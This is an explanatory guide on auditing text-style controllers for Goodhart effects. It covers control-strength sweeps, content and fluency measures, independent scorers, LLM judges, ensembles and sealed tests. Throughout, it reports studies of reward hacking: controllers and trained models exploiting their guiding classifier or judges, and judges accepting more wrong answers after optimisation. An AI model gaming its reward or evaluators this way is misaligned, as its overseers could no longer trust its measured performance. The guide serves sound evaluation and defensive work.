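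*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters and the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The proxy datasets contain 600 to 300,000 labelled comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so the smallest covers only two prompts. Some runs also add noise to the labels, which makes them more like human ratings.

The gold curve doesn't always turn down. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same constant. This proxy still ranks the outputs correctly, so selecting by it never hurts. The paper also cites an analysis in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If the curve never turns down, the classifier may be good, or the sweep may have stopped too early.

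A controller can show this pattern even without a guiding classifier. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, get worse in a similar way as they move further from the original model.

In a style audit, the gold curve would come from careful readers' judgments. Measures of content, fluency, length and repetition can't replace those judgments, because they can show that the text is getting worse but not whether a rising formality score reflects more formal writing.

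### Read the curves

| As the strength rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Style score rises and the other measures stay level | The controller is in its working range, though the style gain may still be false |
| Style score rises while content or fluency falls | The controller is trading quality for score |
| Style score stays high while the text falls apart | The classifier accepts degenerate text, so its scores beyond this point mean nothing |
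| All measures fall together | The text is breaking down and the classifier reacts to it |
| Style score rises at negative strengths as well as positive ones | The classifier probably responds to damage rather than style |

The third pattern is the most important for a Goodhart audit. Suppose raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 to 4 raises the formality score from 0.80 to 0.93 to 0.97 but lowers the share of distinct word pairs from 0.90 to 0.85 to 0.30. The last 0.04 of the score comes from text that mostly repeats itself, so the auditor should read outputs at multipliers between 2 and 4 to find where the repetition starts.

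A common way to pick a setting is to maximise the style score while keeping quality above a minimum. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steer models towards honesty and compassion. They try many layers and coefficients and keep the setting that produces the most of the target trait while remaining at least 90% as coherent as a well-behaved, unsteered model.

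This rule can select a setting close to one where coherence collapses. In one experiment that added a constant vector to Llama-3.3-70B, compassion peaked at layer 29, and coherence collapsed at high coefficients beyond layer 30. The rule also failed to detect a fault that takes several turns to appear. In longer conversations, constant steering made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across replies. The model repeated itself much less under two methods that steer only the tokens lacking the trait. An auditor should therefore set a minimum for every measure before looking at the style scores, and test the chosen setting on text as long as real users would get.

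### A sweep over steered summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) reports one of the broadest sweeps of this kind, with summaries steered for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Of these, readability is the closest to formality, which the paper did not test.

They built each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and applied it at 11 strengths from −5 to 5. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, on chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. Most settings used 250 documents. They used at least two automatic scorers each for sentiment, toxicity and readability, and measured quality by perplexity, the share of distinct word pairs, and similarity to human summaries.

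Sentiment rose steadily with control strength in Llama 8B. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but had fallen at 5 as the text degraded. Toxicity barely changed below 2, probably because of the model's safety training, and by 2 the text quality had already declined. Similarity to the human summaries was stable between −1.5 and 1.5 when controlling sentiment, but dropped sharply above 1 when controlling toxicity. Beyond 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in every model, though less in larger ones.

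As control strength increased, the model first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article when the target was positive sentiment. At higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, which weakly suggests that they would also be less common with formality. Braun and colleagues found these problems by reading the outputs, so they don't report how often the model invented facts at each strength. To find the strength at which invention begins, an auditor has to check a sample of claims against the sources.

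Some of the damage happens at moderate strengths. In one example, a strength of −1 plus a prompt asking for complex language produced a summary about the US debt ceiling in which the country was "precipitating a global economic calamity". The summary also contained "precipitating a calamitous event", "precipitate a cataclysmic collapse" and "a precipitous decline". A count of distinct word pairs would hardly detect this repetition, because almost all the word pairs differ, and a formality classifier might well give the summary a higher score for it.

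#### Steering compared with prompting

The comparison with prompting for the smallest Llama model shows why two or three strengths are not enough. These are averages on news articles:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
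| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Doubling the steering strength had a far larger effect on sentiment than prompting did. On reading difficulty, steering at 1 did no better than the prompt, and steering at 2 made the text harder again. The standard deviation also doubled, from 2.8 to 5.7, so some of the summaries had probably broken down. In Llama 3B, combining prompting with steering above a strength of 2 made the readability scorers disagree. Disagreement between two scorers that used to agree is an easily checked warning sign that the text has left the range in which either works.

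Prompting had a negligible effect on quality, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did. Combining the two gave the strongest control. With both, Gemma 12B reached an average sentiment shift of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. The combination also lowered quality more at high strengths, so it was the better choice only at moderate ones. If a steering paper leaves out a prompted baseline, its method may be lowering quality to get control that a sentence of instructions would have given with negligible loss.

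### Content measures that reward copying

A sweep of control strength depends on reliable measures of content and fluency, but the usual content measures are seriously flawed. They compare the rewrite with the source by word overlap or embedding similarity, so they give unchanged text the top score, as the copying baseline showed. They also lower the score for every change, including the style changes the controller is supposed to make.

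Previous studies nonetheless found that these measures agree fairly well with human ratings. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the test data made the measures look better than they are. In existing data, successful rewrites tend to stay close to the source and failed ones tend to drift from it, so a measure of similarity appears to measure whether meaning was preserved.

To separate the two, they built 500 test examples over six tasks, including 100 on turning informal text formal. Each source sentence got two rewrites, one that kept the meaning but changed the style and wording a lot, and one that stayed close to the original wording but contained an error, such as a swapped, missing or invented detail. They wrote 100 of the examples by hand and had GPT-4o-mini generate the rest in steps. Three people rated each example, with high agreement on content (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where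 1 is perfect).

One of the handwritten sources was "President of China lunches with Brazilian President." In the faithful rewrite, the two "Great Presidents" strengthen ties over lunch, while in the faulty one, the Chinese president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady. The faulty rewrite keeps six of the source's seven words and the faithful one keeps three, so a measure based on word overlap scores the faulty one higher.

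For formality, the correlations with human content ratings were as follows. The first column uses the system outputs that Lai and colleagues had people rate:

| Content measure | Existing formality data | New formality examples |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.47 | −0.21 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.69 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
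| BLEURT (a model trained to rate similarity) | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Pauli and colleagues' likelihood measure | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style was intended | 0.84 | 0.88 |

BERTScore costs less than an LLM judge and does almost as well on the existing data, so an auditor could reasonably have chosen it, but it is close to useless on the new examples.

The new set is deliberately hard, with faithful rewrites that differ more from the source than the faulty ones do. The low correlations therefore show that these measures can fail, but not how often they fail on real outputs. But the auditor most needs a content measure to work at high control strength, where conditions are similar because the controller changes the wording a lot and sometimes invents details.

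The likelihood measure in the table takes the intended style into account. A language model reads the source and computes the probability of each word of the rewrite under three instructions: rewrite the sentence in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

A word that is unlikely under all three instructions probably adds something new. The measure uses only words that are present, so it may miss a dropped detail. It also did not work on the sentiment examples, where the correlation was 0.09.

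An auditor who has only a similarity measure can use the human references to see how much similarity a faithful rewrite normally loses. If the references have a similarity of 0.80 to the source, and the controller's outputs fall from 0.95 to 0.80 as the control strength rises, the drop is no cause for alarm. The 0.95 may be a problem, because it suggests that the controller was barely changing the text.

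### Perplexity and repetition

For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

so it is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before. A loop is very easy to predict. Suppose a fluent text has tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, which gives a perplexity of 10. A broken text of 100 tokens starts with 10 strange ones at 0.02, then repeats them until the end, with the repeated tokens at 0.9. Its perplexity is about 1.6, so by this measure it is far more fluent than the good text.

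Perplexity can also be high for fluent text, because it rises with rare but correct wording, which formal writing often contains. Krishna and colleagues add that it has no upper limit and that unnatural sentences made of common words can have low perplexity. In their survey, nine of the ten papers that measured fluency used perplexity. Krishna and colleagues instead used a classifier trained on sentences that people had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical.

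Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, add random vectors to a model's activations so that they can later identify its text. On a question-answering set, this steering lowered the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 8.49 to 6.85, while the score from a separate quality classifier barely changed (0.81 to 0.80). For Ministral-3-8B, perplexity rose from 8.12 to 17.99. Ardoin and colleagues read the outputs, found no disruption and treat this as further evidence against perplexity as a measure of quality. But their quality score also fell, from 0.55 to 0.48, so the rise in perplexity may reflect a real loss of quality in that case.

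They also apply a repetition penalty when they steer. The penalty suppresses loops, so a sweep should apply it at every strength or at none.

Perplexity can miss loops, so the auditor also needs a direct measure of repetition. The share of distinct word pairs is easy to compute, and it changed more than the other quality measures at moderate strengths in Braun and colleagues' sweep. It falls as texts get longer, so the auditor should compute it on the same number of words from each output. For conversations, Herbster and colleagues count the sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn and the four-word sequences repeated from earlier turns. Both counts rise as any conversation goes on, so the auditor should compare them with counts from an unsteered conversation of the same length.

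### Averages hide sentences that fail

Five good measures can still mislead if the auditor averages each one over the whole test set. Take two systems that each rewrite four sentences, all of them fluently:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, style | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| System A, similarity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| System B, style | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
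| System B, similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two systems have identical averages, but System A never produces a sentence with both the right style and the right meaning, while System B does half the time.

Krishna and colleagues' joint score multiplies the measures for each sentence before averaging:

J = (1/N) Σ style(x) · similarity(x) · fluency(x)

Style and fluency are each scored 0 or 1, so a sentence that fails either one scores 0 overall. System A gets (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.1, and System B gets (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. In the survey, only 5 of 23 papers combined their measures into one number, and only 3 did so sentence by sentence.

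The auditor can also compare J with the product of the three averages. On GYAFC, this product is almost the same for UNMT (0.202) and the copy-or-retrieve null controller (0.204), but UNMT's J is 0.200 and the null controller's is only 0.073. UNMT's J is close to its product, so its successes on the three measures are spread roughly at random over its sentences. If J drops well below the product as the strength rises, the controller is starting to behave like the null controller, perhaps by ruining some texts and leaving others untouched.

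Errors in the measures that J combines can also distort J. If the style classifier gives too high a score to text with more full stops, and the controller adds them without changing the meaning, J will rise along with the style score. The auditor should therefore plot J alongside the separate measures.

### Changes nobody asked for

A controller can also change something that none of the five curves measures. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) gives an example from outside style control, a steering vector meant to stop Llama-3-8B from agreeing with whatever a user says. The vector was built from replies that agree and replies that disagree.

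Dual-stance evaluation tests both sides of each topic in separate conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is just going along with the user. On a factual topic, one side is correct, and a good intervention should not change how often the model agrees with it.

Without steering, the model agreed with about 93% of the opinions on topics where it agreed with both sides, and with about 96% of the true statements. These figures fell to 33% and 78% at a strength of 1, and to 9% and 72% at a strength of 2. The vector removed most of the agreement with opinions, as intended, but it also made the model less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test using only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

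The fluency measures did not detect the side effect either. Up to a strength of 2, at least 88% of replies were valid and their length showed no steady decline. The output collapsed only at a strength of 4. The size of the side effect depended on the prompt. At a strength of 1, agreement with true statements fell by 30 points under a neutral prompt, but by only 3 under one that set up a chat between friends. The study covers one model and a few dozen topics, so the numbers may not carry over to other models.

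The method carries over easily to formality. Formal writing contains more hedging, so a formality vector might make a model less likely to give a plain "yes". The auditor can check for this by asking factual questions with known answers at every strength. The sweep should also include source texts with parts that should not change, such as a news report that quotes a text message.

#### Measure several attributes at once

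Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, turn unwanted changes into a number. They score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas, and rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1. The source, the request and the output then become three points in the same space: *z*₀, *z*\* and *ẑ*. The distance from *z*\* to *ẑ* is the steering error, which has two parts:

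- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- **Orthogonality** is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement.

Suppose a user wants formality to rise by 0.4 and reading difficulty to stay the same, but both rise by 0.3. Formality falls 0.1 short of the target, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The unwanted change in reading difficulty is 0.3 and the total change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71. A formality score alone would show three quarters of the requested change but miss the rise in reading difficulty.

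Real models do about this badly. The best Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, had a median orthogonality of 0.718, which means that the direction of change in its rewrites was typically about 46 degrees away from the one requested. Most requests named three of the four attributes, so part of this error comes from changing the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount, but hardly better at avoiding side effects.

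When asked only to make a text harder to read, the 70-billion-parameter model also made it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move formality and reading difficulty in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. An auditor of a formality controller should therefore add reading difficulty to the plot and include some requests for text that is formal but easy to read.

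Chang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to reduce the steering error on these two attributes. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but this result is circular because the same formulas produced both the reward and the score. Mean orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's figure was low partly because it copied the source unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases, and a copy has no side effects. Training ended the copying, and average BLEU overlap with the source fell from 0.864 to 0.529. A content curve based on BLEU would have shown this drop as a heavy loss of meaning.

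They also rewarded the two parts of the error separately. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects got orthogonality down to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose to 1.463, higher than the 1 it would have scored by returning the source unchanged.

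## Score the outputs with a measure the controller has not used

A sweep shows how much a controller degrades content and fluency, but its style curve is only as reliable as the scorer used to produce it. If that scorer also guided the controller, the auditor needs a second measure that was not used to produce or select the text. A gain on both measures is more credible than a gain on the first alone, though how much more depends on which errors the two measures share.

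### Compare the controller's drop with a rival's

Mix and Match samples from its guiding classifier, so Mireshghallah and colleagues expected it to score well on that classifier. They therefore added an outside classifier for sentiment and formality. In one test, the system continued 14 short prompts with positive or negative text. They compared it with PPLM, which uses its own small classifier, not the one that guides Mix and Match.

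| Length in tokens | Mix and Match, guiding classifier | Mix and Match, outside classifier | PPLM, same guiding classifier | PPLM, outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.3% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 60.7% |

At 12 tokens, Mix and Match's score drops 29.2 points when an outside classifier replaces the guiding one as scorer. Part of the drop may occur because the search found texts that the guiding classifier overrates. The rest comes from the outside classifier's own mistakes, which would lower the score of good text too.

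PPLM's drop helps to separate the two, because PPLM had no chance to exploit Mix and Match's classifier directly. It lost 13.7 points. Subtracting this from 29.2 leaves 15.5 points that look like gaming, but the subtraction assumes that the outside classifier's mistakes cost both systems the same number of points. They usually don't. Suppose a share *q* of the texts have the target sentiment, the others have the opposite one, and a classifier labels either kind correctly with probability *a*. Then

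score − ½ = (2a − 1)(q − ½)

The outside classifier's mistakes therefore shrink a system's lead over chance (50%) by a fixed factor, so a system with a bigger lead loses more points. At 12 tokens, PPLM keeps 37% of its lead (8.0 of 21.7 points) and Mix and Match keeps 34% (15.1 of 44.3). The figures are 31% and 34% at 20 tokens, and 45% and 42% at 50 tokens. On this reading, the outside classifier's error could explain nearly the whole gap.

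That doesn't rule out gaming by Mix and Match. With 560 texts at each length, PPLM's 8-point lead is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so there could still be a good deal of gaming. One of Mix and Match's "positive" samples was "the country is noted for attracting a quarter-million tourists", which is hardly positive. Human ratings of sentiment could have settled the matter, but the raters in this test judged only fluency.

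The results on rewriting Yelp reviews to reverse their sentiment are more informative, because they include human references:

| Text | Guiding classifier | Outside classifier | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 83.7% | 85.6% | 5.8 |
| Variational model | 84.9% | 79.8% | 4.2 |
| UNMT | 84.9% | 80.2% | 3.7 |
| Mix and Match, more weight on style | 97.5% | 90.0% | 2.8 |
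| Mix and Match, more weight on staying close to the source | 94.7% | 82.9% | 1.8 |

When the outside classifier scores the outputs, the first version of Mix and Match keeps 84% of its lead over chance, close to the two baselines' 86% and 87%, and still beats them by about 10 points. The second version keeps only 73%. It changes fewer than two words per sentence, and such small edits seem to flip the guiding classifier's label more often than another classifier's.

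Both sentiment classifiers are BERT models trained on Yelp reviews, so they probably share many errors, and the true drop could be larger. The same comparison doesn't work for the paper's formality results, because they don't split the guiding classifier's scores by direction, and the outside classifier rejected most of the human references when formal was the target.

### Optimise each measure in turn

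Mireshghallah and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows more directly how little a good score proves when the same measure guided the generation. The task was to give the characters in short stories more or less agency, for example by turning "mary needed new shoes" into "mary got new shoes". They used two automatic measures of success, a trained classifier and a published list of verbs that convey high or low agency. They optimised for the classifier, then the word list, then both, and scored every version on both measures.

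| System | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Source text, unchanged | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Mix and Match, optimising the classifier | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Mix and Match, optimising the word list | 23.1% | 86.0% |
| Mix and Match, optimising both | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| PowerTransformer | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| PowerTransformer, favouring verbs on the list | 77.2% | 85.0% |

PowerTransformer is an earlier system built for this task. The version of Mix and Match that optimised the classifier beats plain PowerTransformer by 32 points when scored with that classifier, but the two are level when scored with the word list.

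Optimising for the word list raises the classifier's score by only 16 points over the source, while optimising for the classifier raises the word-list score by 59. A system can satisfy a word list by inserting one listed verb, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

The version that optimised both measures scores about 90% on each. Neither score is an independent check, although their agreement would look like confirmation in a paper that reported only this row. Mireshghallah and colleagues themselves attribute the strong word-list results to building the metric into the sampling objective.

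### Degrees of independence

A second measure can differ from the guiding classifier in several ways, and each difference removes some shared errors.

| What differs | Example for formality | Errors the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same RoBERTa model, fine-tuned again on GYAFC with a new random seed | Anything the data or the architecture encourages |
| Training data | A classifier trained on GYAFC's other domain | The habits of the crowd workers who wrote the formal versions |
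| Labels | A regressor trained on the older ratings from −3 to +3 | Whatever the underlying language model learned in pretraining |
| Model family | An LLM judge from another developer | Preferences common to models that learned from similar text |
| Kind of measure | Readers' judgements, or counts of slang and contractions | A mistaken idea of what formality is |

Even a second classifier that differs from the controller's only in its weights can expose some gaming. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that aligning a language model to one reward model, which scores answers for general quality, did not improve its scores from another reward model trained on the same data. They also found that ensembles of reward models generalised better when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Two classifiers fine-tuned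 from the same public RoBERTa checkpoint are therefore less independent than two with separately pretrained bases.

Changing the kind of measure can overturn a result. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its own programming. In one example, they asked the steered model whether it would authorise a more formal tone. It chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when given two options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. A second multiple-choice test would probably have given the same result as the first.

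The table shows how the measures differ, but which one is best depends on the controller. A word list works differently from a classifier, but it is useless as a second measure if the controller optimised that list. An auditor has to check a measure's independence against the controller's whole history, including its training data and how its settings were chosen.

### What a partly independent measure gets wrong

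Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out how far a partly independent audit can mislead. Their subject is AI systems that improve themselves under an automatic judge, but the algebra applies to any controller fitted to a scorer. Let *u* be the true quality of a system's output and *b* the guiding judge's systematic bias towards it. Then

guiding score = u + b + noise

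second score = u + λb + noise

The coefficient λ is the share of the guiding judge's bias that carries over to the second measure. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if the second measure is the same judge used in the same way. Now subtract the score before control from the score after it. If the second measure's noise averages zero for every system the search could have selected, what remains is

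expected gain on the second measure = true gain + λ × (change in b)

Suppose we compare two formality controllers, with all gains in points on one common scale:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| True gain | 20 | 30 |
| Change in the guiding classifier's bias | 30 | 5 |
| Gain on the guiding classifier | 50 | 35 |
| Gain on a second measure with λ = 0.5 | 35 | 32.5 |
| Gain on a second measure with λ = 0.2 | 26 | 31 |

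B is better by 10 points, but the guiding classifier scores A 15 points higher. A second measure with λ = 0.5 reduces A's lead to 2.5 points but still ranks A first, so a paper could report that its result "holds under an independent classifier" and still name the wrong winner. The second measure ranks B first only when λ is below 0.4.

The two automatic scores can't reveal λ, because there are three unknowns (the true gain, the change in bias and λ) and only two gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that estimating λ takes a reference whose errors are unrelated to *b*, such as an expert panel with measured agreement or a fixed set of labelled texts. If readers put A's true gain at 20, then

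λ = (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.5

The scores must also share a scale, and the average score difference between a source sentence and its human reference can again serve as the unit. If a scorer's output isn't roughly linear in formality, λ will still have some error.

A different model family does not guarantee a small λ, as Chen and colleagues stress. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives an example from a task with known correct answers. Training a model to satisfy three LLM judges at once raised the three-judge ensemble's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. True accuracy did not change, so an auditor who relied on the fourth judge would have reported a large improvement where there was none.

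The judges in that study regained their accuracy when they had to commit to their own answer before grading. In one such test, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Formality has no single correct answer to commit to, so this remedy doesn't apply directly.

### LLM judges as the second measure

An LLM judge seems like a good second measure to use alongside a classifier trained on GYAFC, because it needs no GYAFC labels, can rate the degree of formality, and can read a whole email instead of one sentence. Checking whether its ratings agree with people's requires human raters, but an auditor can test some of its weaknesses without them.

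#### What the judge sees

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six LLM judges rate the same answers twice, once alone and once alongside other people's supposed views on the question. Since the answers were identical, any systematic change in the ratings came from the judge. On one benchmark, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the other views were correct and lower ones when they were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings barely changed. Even without the extra context, the four open-weight judges agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235).

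The judges also rated answers already known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, they gave right answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When they could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A statistical model fitted to the ratings had passed its usual checks even though the judges separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

This study concerned factual quality, and the rubric told the judges to ignore style. The four open-weight judges are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger ones may be steadier. The design carries over to formality all the same:

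- Show the judge the same material for every system, and leave out the system's name, its control strength and the outputs of its rivals.
- Mix in human references and unedited informal sources, and check that the judge separates them clearly.
- Report each judge's results separately, since an average can hide two judges that disagree about which system is better.

If the judge needs the source text to rate content preservation, the auditor can ask for the formality rating in a separate call that contains only the output. Otherwise a very informal source may make an ordinary rewrite look formal by contrast.

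#### Preferences for particular models' writing

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models have another kind of bias, a preference for the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the study computed how probable each of 4,800 answers was under that model compared with a panel of others, then correlated these relative probabilities with the answers' rewards.

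The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. In those cases, by this rough measure, resemblance to a single model's writing accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks. Fein and colleagues count this bias among those that resist their simple correction, which removes one direction from the reward model's activations.

If a formality judge has a similar bias, a controller could raise its score by writing more like the favoured model, without changing the text's formality. The evidence for this is indirect, because the reward models rate general quality and were not prompted about style. An auditor can test for the bias by having several language models rewrite the same sentences formally. The judge has the bias if it scores some models' versions as more formal when readers find them all equally formal.

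Removing a known bias can also create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues compared short correct answers of about 170 words with padded correct answers of about 480. An older reward model scored the padded ones higher. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove this preference. Those models penalised padding so much that they more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An auditor should therefore measure the direction of a judge's length bias before correcting for it.

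#### When the judge also chose the outputs

If a judge was used to pick the best of several candidate outputs, set the steering coefficient or choose the checkpoint, it is part of the controller and no longer a second measure.

Scoring the selected text again with the same judge does not fix this, because part of the judge's error is stable across calls, such as a bias toward long sentences. A new call redraws only the part that varies. In the earlier best-of-16 example, if half of the error variance is stable, a new rating of the selected text still overstates its true style by half. A new prompt for the same judge may remove some of the stable error, but the auditor would have to measure how much.

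The better remedy is to select outputs with one judge and score them with a different measure. If the outputs are already fixed and the budget allows only one judge, the auditor can instead score a randomly chosen candidate for each prompt. This gives an uninflated estimate of what the controller produces without selection, provided the same judge was not also used to choose the controller's settings.

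### Do ensembles help?

A natural response to one unreliable scorer is to average several. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this buys. If *J* judges each have an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their mean error is

Var = σ² (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) ρ)

Averaging removes errors that are specific to one judge. The part that all the judges share stays, however many there are. An equivalent way to put this is that *J* correlated judges are worth

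J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ if ρ is positive.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

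The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

These results are weaker evidence against using a panel than they seem, because an auditor without labels doesn't know which judge is best. On the first dataset, a judge picked at random would score 67.5% on average, 4.5 points below the panel of nine. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles of reward models did better than single ones when outputs were optimised against them. An ensemble is a sensible precaution against choosing a bad scorer.

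An ensemble is much weaker protection against a controller that optimises the ensemble itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgements of several evaluators. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in the run the reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell, as had also happened with one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the optimised model converges on the one that is optimal for its members' average reward. This is the right model if the members are unbiased, but adding members does not remove a bias they share.

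The amount of search also matters. When a controller picks the best of *K* candidates by the ensemble's score, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement, apart from any constant offset, by √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* reflects the variance of the ensemble's error. They assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.58. Replacing one judge with nine that are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges divides it by only about 1.48, so the extra search more than cancels the benefit of the extra judges.

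#### Agreement is not evidence against a shared error

Disagreement between judges is a warning, but agreement gives much less reassurance. Suppose every judge overrates texts with long words by 10 points. The scores would be the same if those texts really were 10 points more formal and the judges made no error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot identify an error that all the judges share.

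An outside reference can reveal an error that all the classifiers share. But if the auditor treats one strong but noisy LLM judge as the truth, the judge's mistakes will also look like shared error. For example, if the true shared error has a variance of 0.3 and the judge has an independent error with a variance of 0.2, the estimated shared variance will be 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab use two references. The auditor computes each classifier's error against each reference, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the references make unrelated mistakes, their noise no longer distorts the estimate, which returns to 0.3. For formality, a reader panel and an LLM judge would make a better pair than two LLM judges, which may well share mistakes.

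#### The combining rule can decide the winner

*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* scores sentiment control systems with three classifiers, and the ranking depends on how the results are combined. GeDi, which contrasts one model's predictions for the desired sentiment with its predictions for the opposite one, scored 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. Prior CTG, which steers through a learned prefix, scored between 92.3% and 92.8% on all three. Prior CTG ranks first and GeDi third when the scores are averaged, but a majority vote among the classifiers swaps their positions, with GeDi at 97.4%.

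The classifier that gave GeDi a low score comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG. It was the least accurate of the three on ordinary Yelp reviews (85.7%) and missed 27% of one class, apparently the positive reviews. GeDi was also weaker on positive targets. Prior CTG did equally well on the other two classifiers, so this doesn't show that it was fitted to this one, but it is a reason to report all three scores and not only the average.

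### Keep the measure independent

A measure can stop being independent of the controller if researchers use its scores to revise the controller. Each revision partly fits the controller to the measure's errors.

**A sealed final test** prevents this. The researchers fix the controller, control strength, prompts, baselines and scorer in writing, then run the scorer once. Chen and colleagues describe a search without such a test that tries 99 changes to a system, none of which helps, and keeps each change that raises the measured score. On average, the search accepts 4.2 of the changes, and the measured score rises by 2.51 standard deviations of the scoring noise. The expected gain on a test not used in the search is zero.

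They also found that researchers took this precaution in 60% of 90 studies of self-improving AI systems, evaluating on tasks that had played no part in selection. In a hand-coded sample, the share was 45%. In some of the other studies, researchers chose a checkpoint using the same benchmark on which they reported results.

The auditor should seal a scorer as well as the prompts, because λ is still 1 if the scorer is the one that guided the controller. Preferably, someone outside the project should keep the sealed scorer. Researchers who need to check the sealed score more than once can use methods that limit how much each check reveals, such as the reusable holdout, which Chen and colleagues cite. They also cite studies of the ImageNet and Kaggle benchmarks that found less overfitting from reuse than worst-case theory predicts, so researchers who check a sealed score one extra time should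 report this as a flaw but need not discard the result.

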